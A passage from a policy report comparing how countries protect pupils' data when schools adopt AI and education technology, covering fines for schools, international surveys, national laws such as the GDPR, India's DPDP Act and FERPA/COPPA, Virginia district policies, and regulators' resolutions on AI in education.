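The opinion seems right on the text of Article 83(7). If a country could call any subsidised organisation a public body, it could also exempt private hospitals and care homes from fines. But the result is awkward for schools, because most pupils in Flanders attend subsidised schools under private management. The regulator could fine these schools for a survey that a state school could send out without risking a fine.

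### Whether to fine schools at all

The objection to fining schools is that they have no shareholders, so the money comes out of what they spend on pupils. After a €20,000 fine, a school might have to do without a teaching assistant for several months, and the pupils whose rights it breached would lose that help. Italy keeps its fines small. It fined one school €2,000 for telling the mayor a pupil's vaccination status (Holzhofer, *2.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Istituto Omnicomprensivo Ancel Keys di Castelnuovo Cilento*, 2026) and another €4,000 because poor anonymisation exposed a pupil's health data (Holzhofer, *4.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Istituto Comprensivo Montelibretti*, 2026).

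Small fines may not deter much either. Skellefteå's board expected its cameras to save 17,280 hours a year, so its fine came to about SEK 12 (just over €1) per hour saved in one year. A board that believed that estimate could have considered the fine worth paying. The regulator's warning that further use would probably be illegal was the bigger threat, because it put the whole saving at risk. Larger fines can take years to settle and may never be paid. The Dutch regulator fined the municipality of Enschede €600,000 in 2021 for tracking shoppers through their phones' wifi signals, and Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026) reports that the city finally avoided paying in July 2026.

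Reprimands take no money away from pupils, but there is little sign that they change much by themselves. The Department for Education had tightened access to its database, and Chelmer Valley had completed its risk assessment, before either received one. A published reprimand may still warn other schools, and head teachers probably dislike bad publicity more than a modest fine. Both effects depend on people noticing the reprimand, and they are unlikely to notice a third or fourth for the same mistake.

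For schools, orders and bans look like a better first step than fines. They correct the problem without taking money from the classroom, and in Denmark they forced changes in 53 municipalities and eventually at Google. But the Danish ban also disrupted teaching, because pupils relied on the laptops for their schoolwork, and the regulator suspended the ban within two months. An order with a deadline avoids most of that disruption.

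Regulators need a way to penalise schools that ignore their orders. Under the GDPR, ignoring an order can draw the highest fines, but a complete exemption for public bodies removes that threat. Sweden's cap seems the better model because it keeps fines affordable for municipalities while still letting the regulator fine one that refuses to comply.

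## How safeguards differ between countries

Sweden can fine a municipality for misusing pupils' data, while Belgium largely exempts its municipalities from fines, although both countries apply the GDPR. Safeguards differ more between countries with different data protection laws. In some of these countries, a school can start scoring pupils without stating a legal basis or assessing the risks, and no regulator can order it to stop.

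### What the international studies measured

The best-known comparison dates from the pandemic. Human Rights Watch (2022) examined 163 education technology products that 49 countries had recommended for online lessons. It found that 145 of them (89%) monitored children or had the capacity to, including outside school hours. According to Human Rights Watch's *Explore the data*, the sample consisted of 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 products that came in both forms. The investigation included technical tests as well as an analysis of policies, and Human Rights Watch identified 290 companies that had collected, processed or received children's data since March 2021. (Its first announcement counted 164 products.)

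The 89% figure for 49 countries includes both products that monitored children and products that only had the ability to. Tracking code in an app shows that data can leave a child's phone, but not what the recipient does with it. The figure also covers products that governments recommended in an emergency, and many of those will have changed since. The ICO has more recently audited 28 major suppliers to schools, and 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* describes the findings as concerning but unsurprising. Auditors can look inside a company, which outside testers cannot do, but this audit covered only suppliers to British schools, so it cannot replace the international figure.

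The 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* from UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, found that only 16% of countries explicitly guaranteed data privacy in education by law. Pupils in the other 84% could still be protected by a general law like the GDPR, which covers schools even if it never mentions them. The later surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether the 16% has risen.

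In September and October 2022, the Council of Europe invited the education ministries of its 46 member states to answer 65 questions about AI. *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Education Across Europe* (Chounta, Cyndecka and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 25 usable replies. Fifteen countries had data policies for AI in education, covering matters such as consent and data handling, but only four of the 23 that answered the question had a specific policy on using AI systems in education. Five said they regulated AI and education, and four said they monitored or evaluated it.

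Some countries were already using AI for the tasks that matter most for pupil data. Six reported using it for attendance and registration, four for admissions, and three for keeping pupils in school or predicting dropout. Twelve countries consulted their data protection authority when drawing up their plans for AI and education, but only three consulted parents.

Chounta and colleagues call the results inadequate because many answers lacked detail and 21 countries supplied nothing usable. A ministry also may not know what its schools have bought. The survey closed a month before ChatGPT was released and almost two years before the EU AI Act became law.

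In a more recent review, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, examined how countries govern data in education technology. It worked with UNESCO and the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities. The evidence included a survey completed by 23 authorities and consultations in five regions. UNICEF's *Data Governance for EdTech* recommends stronger laws and business models that respect children's rights, among other things. The report is more useful for ideas and examples than for statistics, because 23 authorities that chose to answer cannot represent the world.

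In April 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly also asked its members and observers about AI in schools, including who decides to introduce it and what worries regulators most. Its *Digital Education Working Group Report* (2025) records 35 responses by the 17 June deadline but gives no results, because the analysis had not begun. Those responses provide little information, given that the education working group alone had 92 members and observers. Fifty of the 92 were European, so regulators from Africa and Latin America have had a much smaller part in this work.

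### Four ways protection can fail

These studies can make countries with different problems look alike. A pupil may lack protection because her country has no general data protection law, or because the law exempts schools. Elsewhere the law applies, but nobody has the time or guidance to apply it in schools. Other schools have good guidance but do not follow it.

Neither the United States federal government nor Wisconsin has a general data protection law. When Wisconsin introduced its dropout scores, it did not have to name a lawful basis or carry out an impact assessment, and parents who objected had no independent data protection authority to complain to. Narrower laws give American pupils some protection, but they mostly cover who can see a record, not what a school may calculate from it.

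India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires verifiable parental consent and prohibits tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and aiming advertising at them. This is stricter than the GDPR, which has no outright ban on tracking children. But the government's rules of November 2025 exempt educational institutions from both the consent requirement and the ban when they track pupils for their educational activities or for the safety of enrolled children.

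India needed some exemption from its ban on tracking children, because a literal ban could have made attendance registers illegal. But "educational activities" is broad enough to include a dropout model or software that logs every click, and "safety" could cover cameras throughout a school. The exemption depends on the school's purpose, not on whether a less intrusive method would work, so a facial recognition register like the one Karnataka is planning would probably qualify. Schools still may not process data in ways likely to harm a child's well-being, but a parent would have to show that harm. Under the GDPR, the school has to show that its system is necessary. India could have written a narrower exemption that covered only attendance, marks and emergencies.

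In Ghana, the difficulty is applying the law in schools. The Data Protection Act of 2012 sets stricter rules for children's data, and a commission is responsible for enforcing it. On 24 April 2026 the president launched a national AI strategy that aims to train more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) compared the strategy's education plans with what schools would need to carry them out, and found that safeguards for children were underdeveloped.

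Ghana's strategy proposes teaching secondary pupils the basics of data protection and offering teachers training courses. But it does not set out in detail what teachers should know about bias, pupils' privacy or the responsible use of AI in class. Nyaaba and colleagues argue that schools need practical guidance on consent, storage, transfers abroad, profiling and human review. The omission more likely reflects who was consulted than a lack of contact with the regulator, since Ghana's data protection commission helped to coordinate the strategy. Ministries, technical bodies and industry are prominent among those consulted, while teachers, parents and school leaders hardly appear.

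The study examines one document and does not measure practice in Ghanaian schools. A head teacher would also not look in a ten-year strategy for rules on deleting essays. The omission will matter if the million young people start training before anyone has written those rules.

A case in England shows that published guidance can fail to protect pupils' data. In March 2023, two months after the ICO published its conclusions on North Ayrshire's canteens, Chelmer Valley High School started scanning pupils' faces, also without valid consent. The school needed someone to ask for the DPIA before the cameras went live, and more guidance would hardly have helped.

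### Six laws compared

The table compares the rules for state schools, except in entries that refer to private ones. Canada has no single set of rules because provincial law governs its public schools.

| | Usual legal ground | Biometric data | Automated decisions | Impact assessment | Fines for schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Public task laid down in law | Special category | Prohibited in principle, with exceptions | Compulsory if the risk is high | Each country decides for public bodies |
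| UK | Public task laid down in law | Special category; England and Wales also require a parent's written consent | Mostly allowed with safeguards | Compulsory if the risk is high | Possible, but reprimands are more usual |
| Brazil | Public policy laid down in law, in the child's best interests | Sensitive data | Right to ask for a review, though not by a person | When the regulator demands one | Private schools only |
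| India | Consent, or certain state services and benefits | No separate category | No specific right | Only for large or risky organisations that the government names | Possible |
| South Korea | Public duties laid down in law | Sensitive if used to identify someone | Right to refuse or to ask for an explanation, with exceptions | Compulsory for large public databases | Possible, for public bodies too |
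| Canada | Often necessity for an activity authorised by law | Special rules in Quebec | Quebec requires schools to tell people | Compulsory in some provinces, including Quebec | Rare; commissioners mostly recommend or order changes |

Similar entries in the table can lead to very different results for a pupil. Suppose Lena's school, with 1,000 pupils, wants to identify them by their faces. In the EU the school would almost certainly need a DPIA, whatever its size. South Korea's requirement for public bodies generally starts at 50,000 people if a database contains sensitive data, and at a million for other data. A national student information system would meet either threshold, but one school's collection of faces would not. The Korean rule saves small schools a lot of paperwork, but it also means that 100 schools could each install the same cameras without having to assess the risks.

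Countries also differ in the rights they give pupils over automated decisions. In Brazil, a pupil whom software has rejected for a place can ask for a review, but the law does not require a person to carry it out. A school could in principle conduct the review by running the same software again. Brazil's legislators tried to require human review in 2019, but the president vetoed it. The EU's rule is much stronger as written, though a school can avoid it by having a teacher make the decision. India has no specific right concerning automated decisions.

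The column on fines is the least informative guide to what a regulator can achieve. Brazil's authority cannot fine a state education department, yet it stopped Paraná's facial recognition system with a single order. India's law allows penalties of up to ₹2 billion for breaking the rules on children's data, but its main duties take effect only 18 months after the government published the rules in November 2025, so the penalties will be of little use to families until then. They will also matter less in schools than elsewhere, because the exemption frees schools from many of the rules.

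These columns do not show whether the law applies to suppliers. A research centre run by 5Rights Foundation and the London School of Economics analysed regulatory and legal actions in several countries. According to 5Rights' summary, education technology companies had broken data protection law, but the burden fell on schools and local authorities. Denmark fits this pattern, since the regulator issued its orders to municipalities that could not see what Google was doing. A country can therefore have strict penalties for schools without holding the company that designed the product responsible.

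The EU row may also change if the Digital Omnibus keeps the article on legitimate interest that ETUCE opposed. Private schools would benefit more from this article than state schools.

### What American federal law covers

Two federal laws provide most of the national protection for pupil data in the United States. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive money from the Department of Education, which includes nearly every public school. Parents can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them. The school usually needs their written consent before it discloses identifiable records. These rights pass to the pupil at 18, or earlier if she goes to college.

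Under FERPA's "school official" exception, a school may give an outside company pupils' records without asking parents if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and if the school directly controls their use. In this respect the company resembles a processor under the GDPR. But FERPA does not require the detailed contract that Article 28 does, so the terms American districts negotiate with Microsoft are especially important.

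The larger difference is that FERPA controls the disclosure of pupils' data, not its use inside the school. If Lena attended a public school in Ohio, her parents could probably ask to see a dropout score in her file. They could not object to the school calculating it, and the school would not have to show that it needed the score. FERPA also gives her no right to a decision made by a human. The main penalty for a school is the loss of federal funding, which is so severe that it is hard to impose over one careless disclosure. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that families cannot sue under FERPA.

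The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies, not schools. A company whose commercial website or app is aimed at children under 13, or that knows it has users of that age, must get a parent's consent before collecting those children's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

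The amended COPPA rule adds biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. Companies need separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC does not regard disclosure for training AI as integral. Companies must also have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. This limit could have helped pupils whose records PowerSchool held for decades, but COPPA covers only data that companies collect online from children, which excludes most data entered by school offices.

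In the United States, FTC guidance has long allowed a school to consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The FTC proposed writing this into its amended children's privacy rule (COPPA), but left it out because the Department of Education was planning changes to the regulations under FERPA, the federal student records law. In 2026, schools that consent for parents therefore still rely on guidance.

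COPPA also covers only children under 13. Lena would be covered at eleven but lose this protection in the middle of secondary school, about when her records start to affect her future. The GDPR's rule on children's consent has an age limit too, but the rest of the regulation still protects her after she passes it. In the United States, her remaining protection depends on her state. California, for example, bars companies that run online services for schools from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, at any age up to the end of high school.

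### Virginia's school districts

Most American rules on AI in schools come from states and local districts. By 2025, 28 states had published guidance, up from two in 2023, according to *How are AI use and policy changing in schools?* from Virginia Commonwealth University's VCU News. The documents vary greatly. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares them by topic and lists their lengths. Virginia's is five pages and West Virginia's is 44. Both cover data privacy, but only West Virginia's covers how to evaluate a supplier.

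*AI Policy in Virginia Public Schools* (Senechal, Simmons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of ten Virginia districts. According to VCU News, six had no policy that explicitly mentioned AI, and the other four had only some language about it. Two had rules on how teachers could use AI. Most districts had not changed their data privacy systems to protect pupils' records from use in AI tools.

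Some of these findings may be worse than the missing AI policies, because a privacy policy that forbids staff to send pupil records to unapproved companies already covers chatbots, even if it doesn't name them. But Senechal points out that old technology policies mostly cover what pupils may do, and none covers what teachers may do with AI. Teachers, unlike pupils, have access to other people's records.

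A larger sample than these ten districts gives much the same picture. In *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) searched for public documents from 50 of the state's 131 districts, the 15 largest and 35 chosen at random. They found a formal AI policy in 19 districts (38%) and none in 29 (58%), while the other two were preparing one. They also found that 27 districts had published guidelines, which recommend good practice but don't require it.

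In preliminary results from Lee and colleagues, only two of the 23 rural districts had a policy, compared with 17 of the other 27. They expect the statewide gap to be larger, because their sample deliberately included the biggest districts. However, they could not see documents behind staff logins, so they may have missed some districts' rules.

A policy's requirements matter more than its existence. Accomack County requires AI use to comply with privacy laws, which is already mandatory. Rockbridge County limits staff and pupils to approved tools that meet federal privacy requirements, a rule teachers can follow. Gloucester County bars AI systems from processing or transmitting personally identifiable information. This rule is clear and protective, but read literally it would also prohibit an AI search function in the district's own student information system. The researchers found AI training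 for teachers in only eight of the 19 districts with a policy, so teachers in the other 11 may never have had the rules explained to them.

A Virginia law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires the state's education department to write guidance on AI, and school boards will later have to adopt policies in line with it. The definition in the Code of Virginia's *Artificial intelligence system use and safety in instructional settings* includes AI that supports "school operations", so the guidance could cover attendance and enrolment software as well as chatbots in lessons. The law should reduce the number of districts without a written policy, but it will help pupils less if rural boards with no specialist staff simply copy a model text.

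Washington, DC, has a similar gap. OSSE's *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), a survey by the city's education agency, found that 45% of local school bodies reported having written AI guidance for staff and 34% for pupils. When the agency asked what help they wanted, the school bodies ranked model policies on data privacy and security second, behind model policies on using AI for teaching. Many Washington school bodies without rules seem to want someone else to draft them.

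### What the world's regulators have agreed

Regulators have tried to narrow these differences by agreeing on common principles. In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly (2025) adopted a resolution on digital education, which warned that processing children's data in education can carry significant risks for their well-being, privacy and development. In November 2026 it adopted another one specifically on AI in education. France's regulator, the CNIL, chairs the working group behind it and published a summary on 3 December. CNIL's *AI and Education* lists eleven principles:

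1. the best interests of the child as a primary consideration
2. clear roles and responsibilities
3. a legal basis and strict limits on purpose
4. assessments of privacy risks
5. privacy by design and by default
6. accurate data and limits on how long organisations keep them
7. safeguards for automated decisions
8. information security
9. transparency and accountability
10. data processing agreements and careful procurement
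11. rights for children, their guardians and education staff

Ten of the eleven safeguards correspond closely to duties in the GDPR, so most are familiar to a European school. The exception is the child's best interests, which comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Brazil's law makes it a general test, but the GDPR's articles do not. This test could change the result in a case like the dropout score, because a school with a lawful basis and a secure system might still have to explain how being on the list helps the pupil.

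The authorities also made six commitments. They will raise awareness of the risks, encourage members to write more detailed guidelines, promote the resolution to policymakers, and work with international and children's organisations to follow it up. They will also stress the need for a legal framework for AI in schools and share knowledge and resources with each other. Regulators can do all of this without new powers. The CNIL's summary includes no deadline or measurable target for any of the commitments.

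The resolution is not legally binding. The assembly is a forum that cannot make law or punish members for ignoring its resolutions, and the text only encourages and invites schools, companies and governments to act. A parent in Karnataka could not rely on it in court. Its value is mostly practical. A small authority that has never dealt with a marking tool can start from an agreed text, and a regulator in a country with a vague law can cite the resolution when interpreting that law. The US Federal Trade Commission also belongs to the working group, although the United States has never ratified the convention on which the first principle is based.

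Canada's regulators had gone into more detail a year earlier. On 8 October 2025, the country's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners adopted *Protecting the privacy of children and youth* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2025). It is not binding either, but it sets out separately what the commissioners expect of governments, schools and suppliers.

The commissioners want governments to fund privacy training and set standard criteria for choosing education technology, including impact assessments where appropriate. Schools should establish that they need a product before they start to buy one, a step missing from Scotland's AI checklist. They should also consider offering alternatives where possible, and should let pupils use pseudonyms or generic logins. Suppliers should publish their privacy impact assessments, and assess their algorithms before launch and before major updates.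 Small school boards could then read the published assessments instead of repeating the work, and outsiders could find mistakes in them.

FPT Privacy Regulators are also stricter than many contracts about secondary uses. They say suppliers should not use pupils' personal information for marketing, product improvement or AI training without the specific consent of the individual user. This exception is hard to reconcile with their observation, in the same resolution, that children usually have little or no choice about the tools their school selects. For example, a single "accept" button for both the tool and AI training would defeat the purpose of requiring specific consent.

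The commissioners say that many tools, such as exam software that tracks pupils' eye movements, collect biometric data without clear evidence that this is necessary and proportionate. They do not call for a ban, but they ask legislators to recognise explicitly that children's data are sensitive and to update privacy laws, because they expect the risks to grow until governments close the gaps. The commissioners can investigate a school board under existing laws, but in Ontario and Alberta their main response to the PowerSchool breach was a list of recommendations.
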